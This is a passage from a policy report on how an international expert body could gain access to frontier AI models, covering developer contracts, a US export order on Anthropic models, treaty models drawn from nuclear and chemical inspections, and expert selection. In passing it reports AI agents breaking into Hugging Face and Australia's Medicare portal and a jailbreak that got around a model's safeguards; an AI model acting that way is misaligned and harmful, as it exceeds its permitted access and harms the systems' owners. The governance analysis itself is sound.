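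Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo did negotiate the right to disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something and to explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. An expert body that depended on developers' consent would want this useful protection in every contract, because publicity is nearly the only penalty it could impose. It would also have to bargain with each developer separately, and if one allowed interviews and another did not, governments would struggle to compare the resulting reports.

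### The dispute over communication with METR

Outside experts also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Korbak, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but nobody specified what he had said or when. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

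Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. The three researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

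OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company describes a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. It gives no details, saying that employment matters are private. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm.

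Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets and to avoid discussing the dismissals in public. But colleagues who don't know what was forbidden will probably share less than they are allowed to. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Apollo's approved list gives staff some clarity about what is allowed, but it also excludes anyone the company would rather not have interviewed. An expert body should insist on written rules about what staff may share, and on a promise that the developer won't punish anyone who follows them.

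### The export order of June 2026

A developer may be unable to give the experts access even if it wants to. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable was public and had extra safeguards, some of which were lifted in Mythos for a smaller group of users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

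The letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had heard of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) says the report came from Amazon. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. The company argued that other public models could find these flaws without a jailbreak, and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

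The order took effect at once, as The Free Press Journal notes, and it applied only to foreigners. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone worldwide rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. About two weeks of talks followed. In the last full week of June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos to entities the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic started to restore Fable the next day.

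As conditions of the release, Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving either model, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department kept the right to bring back licensing if the company did not meet them or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

This was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Under US rules, giving a foreign national controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export to that person's own country, called a "deemed export". The lawyers were warning businesses with foreign employees and contractors, but an expert body would be in the same position. If it had ten people working at Anthropic's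 offices that Friday and only two were American, the other eight would have had to stop, even if Anthropic wanted them to continue. Taken literally, the order also covered the non-American staff of the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

An expert body could try to prepare for such an order in several ways, none of them very satisfying.

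- It could get export licences in advance for named experts. They would help only if Washington also promised not to suspend them in an emergency, which is exactly when it would want to.
- It could let American members handle the model while the others read the results. The others would then be vouching for tests they could not repeat, and Beijing would hardly trust a report on that basis.
- It could seek diplomatic immunity for its staff. Immunity might protect an expert from prosecution, but the developer would still break the law by granting access.

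The June order also makes the software-flaw case harder, because the US government cut off every foreigner's access on much weaker evidence of a similar ability. If the experts told the host state first, they might lose access before they finished testing, but telling other governments first would give the host state good reason never to admit them again. They would need to agree on the order in which to tell governments before starting work.

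China can restrict access in a similar way. In August 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export licence, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. It could also require export licences for model weights or test results.

Anthropic did not object to state power over releases as such, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. At present the US government can also restrict a release without issuing an order. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, and OpenAI's only reported objection was that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

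### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both the internal and external reports. The external auditor is to check whether the controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

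On 3 December the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. They aim to have the board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Although the president signed the accord, access under it still depends on the companies' consent. The accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so companies could choose very different auditors and give them very different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already counts its November assessments towards the accord. None of the reported terms would stop a company from hiring an international expert body as its auditor, but the body's reports would then go mainly to the company's own board. The body would need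 separate permission to tell any government what it found, and its foreign members would still be subject to export law.

### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the regulator demand access to a model without the company's agreement. Under Article 91, the European Commission's AI Office can request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through a software connection or other technical means, and can ask for source code.

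A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act allows the fines from 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to judge them by.

The Commission could appoint people who also serve on an international expert body. That is probably the quickest way to give such experts compulsory access to an American model, but they would be working for the Commission under its confidentiality rules and could not freely pass their findings to other governments. The Act also mostly concerns models on the EU market and largely exempts research before release, so a model that a developer used only internally might not be covered. And if the US government barred foreigners from a model while the Commission demanded access to it, the developer could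 not obey both. It would most likely obey the US government, which can close its offices, and either pay the EU fine or leave the European market.

### How nuclear inspectors get in

A treaty could settle some of these conflicts in advance, because the host state would have promised to admit the inspectors. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have a right to enter a state only under agreements that the state has signed.

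Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state declares its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then compare the state's records with what they find, take measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. If the agency finds this information inadequate, it can request a special inspection, which may include places the state has not declared.

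In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at sites they had been visiting. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with the model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it declares much more, including uranium mines, research without nuclear material and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can take environmental samples and visit a wider range of places, normally with 24 hours' notice, though two hours may be enough on a site where they are already working. The protocol also lets a state ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets and information that would help others build weapons.

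States can still refuse access. North Korea rejected a special inspection of two sites in 1993 and announced that it was leaving the treaty. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, and inspectors lost the extra access the protocol had given them. The agency cannot force entry, but it has a written standard for judging a refusal, and its board can declare a state in breach and report it to the Security Council.

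### Would an "IAEA for AI" work?

In May 2023, Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed something like an IAEA for AI in *Governance of Superintelligence*. The authority would be able to inspect AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Guterres spoke favourably of a similar agency the following month.

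The case for a treaty has since become stronger. OpenAI narrowed its promise of access between September and November, and an American order cut off access for every foreigner in one evening. A treaty could set notice periods and access terms that neither a company nor a new president could change alone. Governments can leave treaties, but a notice requirement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's three months would at least give experts time to finish their tests. A treaty could also bind the United States and China at the same time, so that neither had to open its laboratories first.

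The comparison is weakest on what inspectors would count. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb, and inspectors can weigh plutonium to check whether any is missing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a cheap drive, and copying it leaves the original unchanged. Inspectors could instead count the specialised chips in a data centre, since large training runs need many of them. But a chip count indicates how large a model someone could train, while the experts in the software-flaw case need to know what a particular model can do.

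A state that signed an AI treaty could pass a law requiring private developers to grant access to their models. Member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention have already passed similar laws, which oblige the owners of private chemical plants to admit inspectors, and inspectors routinely visit these plants. The American law that implements the Additional Protocol provides for a search warrant if an owner refuses.

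Deciding which states would have to accept inspection is a harder political problem. The IAEA's strongest inspection rights apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which civilian facilities to open to inspectors. An AI treaty that followed this model would give inspectors the fewest rights in the two countries that host most frontier developers.

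No treaty gives an international expert body access to frontier models, and governments are not negotiating one. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and gives nobody the right to inspect a frontier model. The IAEA began work in 1957 and adopted its Additional Protocol forty years later. An expert body that waited for similar powers would miss many generations of models. Instead, the body could use the IAEA's notice periods and managed-access rules in its contracts with developers now, and perhaps ask states to make them law later.

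### Why a developer might want the credential

A developer might give international experts access to a model if their approval were useful to it. Before Fable's launch, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. As more countries set up institutes, each may want to run its own tests. A single assessment that many governments accepted would save time and reduce the number of outsiders with access to an unreleased model. It might also reassure customers in Nairobi or Jakarta who have no particular reason to trust a test by the US government. A developer in Anthropic's position in June could have cited an outside technical finding, although the US government might not have listened.

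Shipping has a credential of this kind. Owners pay classification societies to inspect their ships because insurers and ports ask for the certificates, and many would presumably not pay otherwise. If AI developers could likewise choose among several certifiers, they might choose the most lenient. A credential would be worth more if the experts used one public standard and developers could not quietly withdraw from an assessment that was going badly.

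The credential would also appeal most to companies confident in their safeguards and least to those with something to hide. Governments would therefore learn least about the developers that worried them most, unless they made the credential a condition of doing business.

### Market access as leverage

A state that hosts no frontier developer can still decide what companies sell on its territory. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy got these changes without any power over OpenAI's headquarters, but it had not asked to see an unreleased model, which would have been a much bigger demand.

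Several states could make that demand together. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, describes one version, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose regulation of AI met an agreed standard. Member states would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export the chips and other inputs needed to build AI. This scheme leaves each national regulator to inspect companies. An expert body with its own access would need a different condition, such as a rule that no company may sell a frontier model in a member state until the experts have assessed it. Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris principles, or a similar condition among the states that signed the Call for Control, could develop into such a rule.

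Developers would worry more about delay and exposed secrets than about the direct cost of an audit, which is small compared with the revenue from even a medium-sized market. Some would rather stay out of the market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models in the EU, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A small country that set strict conditions alone might get new models late.

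Larger groups have more to offer but also more to lose. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A coalition that required foreign inspection of American models can expect similar threats. A sales ban also does little about models with public weights, which anyone can download, or about agents that a developer uses only internally. It would not have covered the agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, which was not on sale there.

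Public purchasing might be an easier place to start. Governments buy a great deal of software, and they can ask for an independent assessment in a contract without passing a law. A group of health ministries, for instance, could agree to buy only models that the expert body had examined. A company that declined the examination would lose those sales but keep its other customers. Because the threat would be smaller, governments might be more willing to carry it out.

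## How the experts are chosen

Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and most of them learned it at a developer or at one of the handful of organisations that developers allow to test their models. Many own shares in a developer or could easily get a job at one. Researchers outside the companies often depend on donations, and their donors can have interests too. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021 and is a major donor to AI safety research. An expert body would struggle to find people who could settle the software-flaw case if it excluded everyone with such ties, but if it accepted them all, a government or company that disliked a finding could blame it on the experts' interests.

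The body also needs members from many countries, or most governments will see it as a club of the states that have frontier models. But the relevant skills are concentrated in those states.

### How the UN chose its AI panel

The UN faced both problems when it created its AI panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August, provides for 40 members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their employer or government. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed. UN employees can't serve.

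No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. A draft the United Nations (2025) circulated in June limited only nationality. Over the summer, negotiators added the affiliation limit, which prevents a company such as Google from having three people on the panel.

The open call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each seat. Candidates could apply on their own, but governments could also nominate people, and Guterres had to give those nominations "due consideration". AP (2026) reported that the UN's digital office, its telecommunication agency and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. Guterres recommended 40 of them.

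In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions and 72 member states not voting. The two votes against came from Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for a recorded vote. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint about transparency has some basis, because although the UN published its criteria, its account of the process does not explain why it chose these 40 people over the other applicants.

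Ukraine abstained because it objected to one nominee, Andrei Neznamov, an expert on AI governance whom Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine's delegate said that he had close links to state institutions and a management job at a state-owned bank. Since the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine couldn't reject him without rejecting the other 39.

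The panel first met on 3 March and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. All 40 members' terms end on 11 February 2029, so the panel could lose its entire membership at once. That would do more damage to an inspection body than to this panel, because departing members would take with them what they had learned about each developer's systems and habits.

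### Two members per country

The nationality limit allows at most four US or Chinese nationals among the 40 members (10%), and all four places are filled. The two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* warned before the selection that the rule might exclude world-class talent. The rule almost certainly did, since many leading researchers are American or Chinese.

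The limit restricts American influence less than it appears to. According to the posts listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, 11 of the 40 members work at least partly for American universities or American-owned companies, but only two of the 11 are US nationals. Four work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, and count as French, Ethiopian, German and Italian. The other five hold posts at Princeton, Columbia, Carnegie Mellon and Washington University in St Louis, and count as nationals of Senegal, Latvia, the Philippines, Iran, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. No member from a third country works at a Chinese institution, according to the same list, so a Chinese official could reasonably count 11 members on the American side and two on the Chinese side.

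A philosopher and an expert on children's rights make sense on a panel that only summarises research, but the panel's 40 members would be badly placed to inspect a model. None of them works at OpenAI or Anthropic, and only one member's short biography, Lior Rokach's of Ben-Gurion University, mentions cybersecurity. A repeat of the June export order could also shut out 38 of them, except any who also hold US citizenship.

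An expert body could avoid this by applying the nationality limit only to a governing board and hiring its test teams on skill alone. Most testers would then probably come from a few rich countries again, and many board members would have to approve work they could not check.

### The dispute over the panel's independence

Governments widely agreed during the negotiations that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, according to Tony Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He doubts that the panel can be independent when four of its members have their main jobs at US technology firms.

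A UN event in September showed the difficulty. A former Anthropic employee had said that developers believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. When a reporter asked about such statements, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Her employer would like people to be less afraid of AI. But Ressa and Bengio, who don't work for a developer, also criticised alarmist language at the event, so Barral may have been giving her scientific opinion. Listeners can't tell whether her employer's interests influenced her answer, and calling her service "personal" doesn't help them.

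The UN's telecommunication agency has also set up an AI for Good commission that openly includes company leaders. According to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission—Full of Big Tech Execs*, its members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, and the chief executive of Salesforce is co-chair. The commission is unlikely to be mistaken for a neutral assessor. The scientific panel has the harder task of showing that it is neutral, because Salesforce's chief scientist sits on it as an independent expert.

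A second argument was about money. On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The rules require members to disclose conflicts but do not bar people who have them, so the acknowledgement doesn't mean that anyone broke the rules. A tie to a company's donor is also weaker than a job at the company, and a donor may even support a researcher for criticising developers.

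Outsiders need details to judge how serious any of these ties are. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, July 2026) criticized the panel's first report for omitting them. The panel's report named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not give amounts or conditions or declare individual members' interests. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues stressed that they had no evidence of capture. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she was not opposed to the idea.

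Their other main complaint was how the panel ranks topics. The July report put frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and gave much less space to the everyday harms of existing systems. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the report did not explain this order, which matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* why the panel had chosen the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face for its first short brief, and why it treated the case mainly as a failure of the model rather than of the company.

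The choice of case seems easy to defend, since the break-in was among the most serious publicly known AI incidents. The panel could answer the broader criticism by publishing its reasons whenever it picks a topic. An expert body with access to models would have even more need to publish its reasons, because it would have to decide whose model to examine first, and any developer it picked would check whether rivals' employees had helped make that decision.

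The negotiators disagreed much more about independence from governments. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited channel for guiding the panel's administration, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. He thinks that a scientific body loses credibility if governments interfere too much and becomes irrelevant if they have no part in it. The climate panel, the IPCC, lets governments shape the questions, review drafts and approve the summary, but this means its assessments take six or seven years. Frontier models change far too quickly for that. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggested a compromise in its *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), in which an expert committee would write the drafts and a separate advisory council would review them.

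The resolution did neither. According to Oweke, it also left out how the panel should settle its working methods, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. Britain asked the new members to agree among themselves how to use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result. The UN cannot edit the panel's findings, but states still control its future, since the Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in 2027. They already disagree about it. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (Rowan, 2026) reports that in November a UN committee voted only 79 to 57 to approve a Russian draft that dealt partly with support for the panel, over objections from the United States and the European Union.

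### Conflict-of-interest rules

Tucker and colleagues compare how other scientific bodies handle their members' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable public database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential and has a standing committee review them. The critics want the UN AI Panel to publish individual declarations and set up a committee with rules on recusal (stepping aside from a decision because of a conflict of interest).

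An expert body with access to models would also do well to publish what its experts own and who has paid them. It could keep confidential who is examining which model, as METR does.

Recusal has a greater drawback, because it removes the people who know the subject. For example, a body with 12 specialists who can find and exploit software flaws might have to examine an American model without some of them.

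- Four of them own shares in the developer or worked there within the past two years, so they step aside.
- Three others work for national AI institutes that have already tested this model, and would be judging their employers' work.
- The host state refuses to let two more see the model.

Three specialists remain. At the same proportions, the body would need 20 specialists to form a team of five. These numbers are invented, but the real pool is small enough that a strict rule could leave some models with no qualified examiner.

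Milder rules would exclude fewer experts. The body could require its experts to sell their shares, though this would not remove a conflict that comes from an old friendship. It could also let someone with a conflict explain to the team how a developer's systems work, but exclude that person from the tests and from writing the conclusions. In the software-flaw case, a former employee of the developer might be the only person who knows where its logs are incomplete.

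### A panel that experts run

*Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, October 2023) offers an alternative to the UN's way of choosing experts. It suggests a body modelled on the IPCC but with much less room for politics. IPAIS would bring together experts from companies, universities, government and civil society. It would cover only safety and security, and would make no rules. The proposal's seven authors included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection; and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google.

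This method would probably attract the most competent people, because it would allow industry staff and would not require balancing nationalities seat by seat. Developers might also share more with them, because the proposed panel is meant to protect companies' intellectual property well enough that "all major actors feel comfortable sharing information" in detail.

The need to keep developers comfortable also raises the biggest worry about the panel's loyalty. If the panel depends on this, developers have an informal veto over its members, and anyone who has embarrassed a company may never get a seat. The proposal calls for independence from commercial bias and a stable funding base, but leaves the funding source and governance structure for later discussion. It also sets no rules on clearance, pay, recusal or rotation.

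The gaps matter more for a body that inspects models than for one that reads papers. Members without a security clearance (a government's permission to see its secrets) could not use the results of CAISI's classified tests. Industry experts on leave would need to know whether they could keep their shares and return to their old jobs, and the panel would have to pay them enough to make up for any benefits they lost. Without fixed terms, panel members who pick their own successors tend to pick people who think as they do.

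### Experts whom governments nominate

States may trust findings more if they help choose the experts. The *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that Bengio chairs outside the UN, used a version of this approach. Some 30 governments and several international organisations nominated its advisory panel, while independent writers kept control of the text. This worked partly because the report used mostly public evidence. Nominees to an expert body with access to frontier AI systems would handle secrets, so their governments would have much more to gain from influencing them.

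If states nominate the experts, their competence would vary widely. A state with a large AI industry can nominate a skilled tester, but a small state may have only a few qualified people and need them all at home. The body could set an entrance test or ask each state for three names and choose among them. Either would also make it harder for a government to insist on a favourite.

Security clearance is difficult because Russia can vet a Russian nominee thoroughly, but that vetting would make the United States more suspicious. Nuclear inspection has not fully solved this problem either. A state can refuse particular inspectors whom the IAEA proposes, and in September 2023 Iran used a similar power to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. An AI body could limit such exclusions by giving each host state a fixed number of refusals and allowing none after an examination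 has begun.

Ukraine's complaint about Neznamov was about loyalty. A promise to serve in a personal capacity can't protect an expert whose salary, pension or family remains under the nominating government's control. Experts depend less on their home governments if the body pays them, though pay can't remove every kind of pressure. The UN panel's founding resolution provides no salaries, so its members still rely on their ordinary employers.

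Recusal by nationality would be hard to apply fairly. A rule that kept Americans away from American models would remove many of the best testers, and if Chinese experts then took part without them, no American developer would agree to the testing. The International Court of Justice instead allows a judge from a country involved in a case to stay on the bench, and allows an involved country without a judge of its own to appoint one for that case. An expert body could likewise pair nominees from rival states and publish both views if they disagreed.

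Three-year terms like those of the UN panel would give experts time to learn the job, but an expert who spent all three years in meetings would know mainly old models by the end. Staggering the terms so that a third of the seats change each year would bring in people with recent experience and keep enough existing members to train them.

### Staff on loan from national AI institutes

The quickest way to get experienced testers would be secondment, in which an institute lends its employees to the body for a year or two. Staff at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute already have experience with unreleased models and developers' security requirements. Their governments have normally vetted them as well, but their clearances don't automatically apply at the body. A British tester might know about a flaw from classified work and be unable to tell a Kenyan colleague about it.

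Loaned staff also expect to return to their old employer, which will decide their next promotion. After governments misused inspectors they had lent to the UN for work in Iraq in the 1990s, the UN employed the next commission's inspectors itself. An expert body could do the same by having loaned staff take unpaid leave from their institutes and sign contracts with the body. They would promise to take no instructions from any government, as all UN staff must.

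Employing the experts directly would cost more than borrowing them from national AI institutes. The UN sets professional salaries by comparison with the US civil service, and AI developers pay experienced researchers several times as much. If the institutes kept paying the experts they loaned, the body would save money, but rich countries would be favoured. The General Assembly restricted the use of free loaned staff in 1997, after developing countries objected that most came from wealthy states. Loaned AI experts would also come mostly from wealthy states. Kenya was the only African founding member of the international network of institutes, and China was not among the founders.

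Secondment does not remove industry ties either, because institutes recruit from developers. The UK institute grew out of a government taskforce, and *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (Byline Times, 2023) warned that private interests might unduly influence that taskforce. Seconded experts would therefore need to declare earlier industry jobs and any work their institute had done on the model under review. A tester seconded from the UK institute, for example, should not decide whether that institute's work on Fable 5 was good enough.

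Staff rotate as their loans end. Institutes in countries with little access to frontier models would get back people who had worked on them, which might be the best reason for such countries to take part. The risk is that a tester goes straight from the body to a developer with knowledge of that developer's competitors. A one-year ban on such moves would help, but few would sign unless the body paid them during that year. The body should also avoid forcing its best people out too early. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons limits most of its staff to seven years, which keeps posts open to more countries but means it loses experienced inspectors.

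## How much model information states receive

The experts will know more about a frontier model than the governments that appointed them, so someone has to decide how much to tell those governments. For example, if a model can break into common software, the experts could send a one-sentence warning, or they could include the working attacks.

### Four grades of information

The least a state could receive is a yes-or-no conclusion, such as "this model can find and exploit unknown flaws in common software". In response, a government could tell its agencies to install updates faster or put off buying the model, and a treaty could require an emergency meeting after every "yes". But the government couldn't check the conclusion itself, only whether the same experts had been right before. A leak would do limited damage, though it would tell attackers that a model can find such flaws, which might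 encourage them to search with their own models.

A graded risk assessment adds how serious the danger is, under what conditions it arises and how sure the experts are. The experts might report that the model often succeeds for a skilled user and rarely for a beginner, and that two of the nine experts disagreed. A state could then decide which systems to protect first. It could also partly check the experts' judgement by looking for similar models with very different ratings, or by comparing old ratings with later events, though that comparison takes years if the events are rare. If an assessment leaked, thieves would learn which model is most worth stealing.

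The underlying test evidence includes the prompts, tools, transcripts and success counts, and in the software-flaw case the flaws themselves. A state with good testers could check it for mistakes, including the one the developer alleges. If the state could also query the model, it could repeat the tests. But the same evidence would let the state attack other countries' computers. A leak would give criminals the same ability and spoil the tests for later models.

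Finally, a state could receive the model or its technical details, such as the weights or the training methods. With the weights and enough chips, the state could run any test and would not need to trust the experts. It could also use the model for its own purposes. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that stolen weights let others acquire many of a model's capabilities without spending billions on training.

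More information is not always more useful. A government without a testing team can do very little with 5,000 pages of transcripts and would be better off with a clear assessment and someone to explain it. The danger also doesn't rise steadily with each grade of information. One working attack on banking software could do more harm in the short term than a full description of a model's architecture.

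### The trouble with conclusions nobody can check

States often suspect that a rival's warning serves the rival's own interests. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted an AI-assisted ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 and named China as a leading threat. In Global Times' *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat*, Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy replied that Western countries wanted to keep their ability to attack with AI while denying others a deterrent. The Chinese state-run newspaper also cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency (NSA) use its Mythos model for offensive operations. An international body's warning would be harder to dismiss than a British one, but a government that disliked it could still ask to see the evidence.

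The evidence may teach a government that receives it how to attack others, and each additional holder is another possible source of leaks. Suppose each holder has an independent probability p of losing a secret in a given year. With n holders, the probability of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, the risk would be about 49% if the European Commission and the 32 states that had signed the Call for Control by November all held the secret, and about 98% if all 193 UN members did. The 2% is invented, and real governments vary widely in how well they keep secrets, but a large group is likely to leak even if each member is fairly careful.

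Security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from the research organisation RAND, according to ProtoThema, which relays the Financial Times. At that level a company can probably protect its model weights from ordinary criminals but not from a technically advanced intelligence service. A determined state may therefore get the weights anyway, which somewhat weakens the case for secrecy but is a poor reason to give copies to 33 more holders. Experts can also release more information later but can't take any back, so it makes sense to start with less.

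### Filtering in chemical weapons inspections

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has dealt with this problem since 1997. Its inspectors enter factories that hold trade secrets, and some of what they see could help a state make nerve agents. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality annex, the organisation may ask only for the information it needs. It classifies sensitive material at three levels and restricts it to staff who need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

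Member states receive general reports on inspection results, as well as one another's declarations. Inspectors' reports are supposed to contain only facts relevant to compliance. When inspectors analyse a sample at a plant, they can also run the software in a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with a library of relevant chemicals and displays only the matches, so that they learn whether a banned substance is present without learning the company's recipe.

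The convention also lets a member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. The inspected state can use managed access, which lets it remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the analysis of samples to listed chemicals. It may also ask inspectors to choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way.

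Random selection would work well for AI companies' incident logs. Suppose a developer has doctored 20 of its 1,000 days of logs. If the experts read only 100 days, chosen at random, the probability that they miss every doctored day is roughly 0.9²⁰, or 12%. They would have an 88% chance of opening at least one, while the developer kept 90% of its logs private. The experts would still have to recognise that a log had been doctored.

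Filtering makes it easier for companies and states to let inspectors in, but everyone else has to trust whoever does the filtering. The OPCW tried a compromise after someone used a nerve agent on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Britain asked the organisation to test samples independently. It publicly confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but only member states received the evidence, in a classified report that gave the chemical's name and structure. Russia still disputed the result, claiming that a Swiss laboratory had found a different substance. The organisation could answer that this substance came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratories. Sharing the evidence narrowed the dispute to a specific point that other states could judge, though it did not produce agreement.

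Managed access has been tested much less in hostile conditions. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the rules for the hardest cases come mostly from negotiations and exercises.

### A draft treaty that passes everything on

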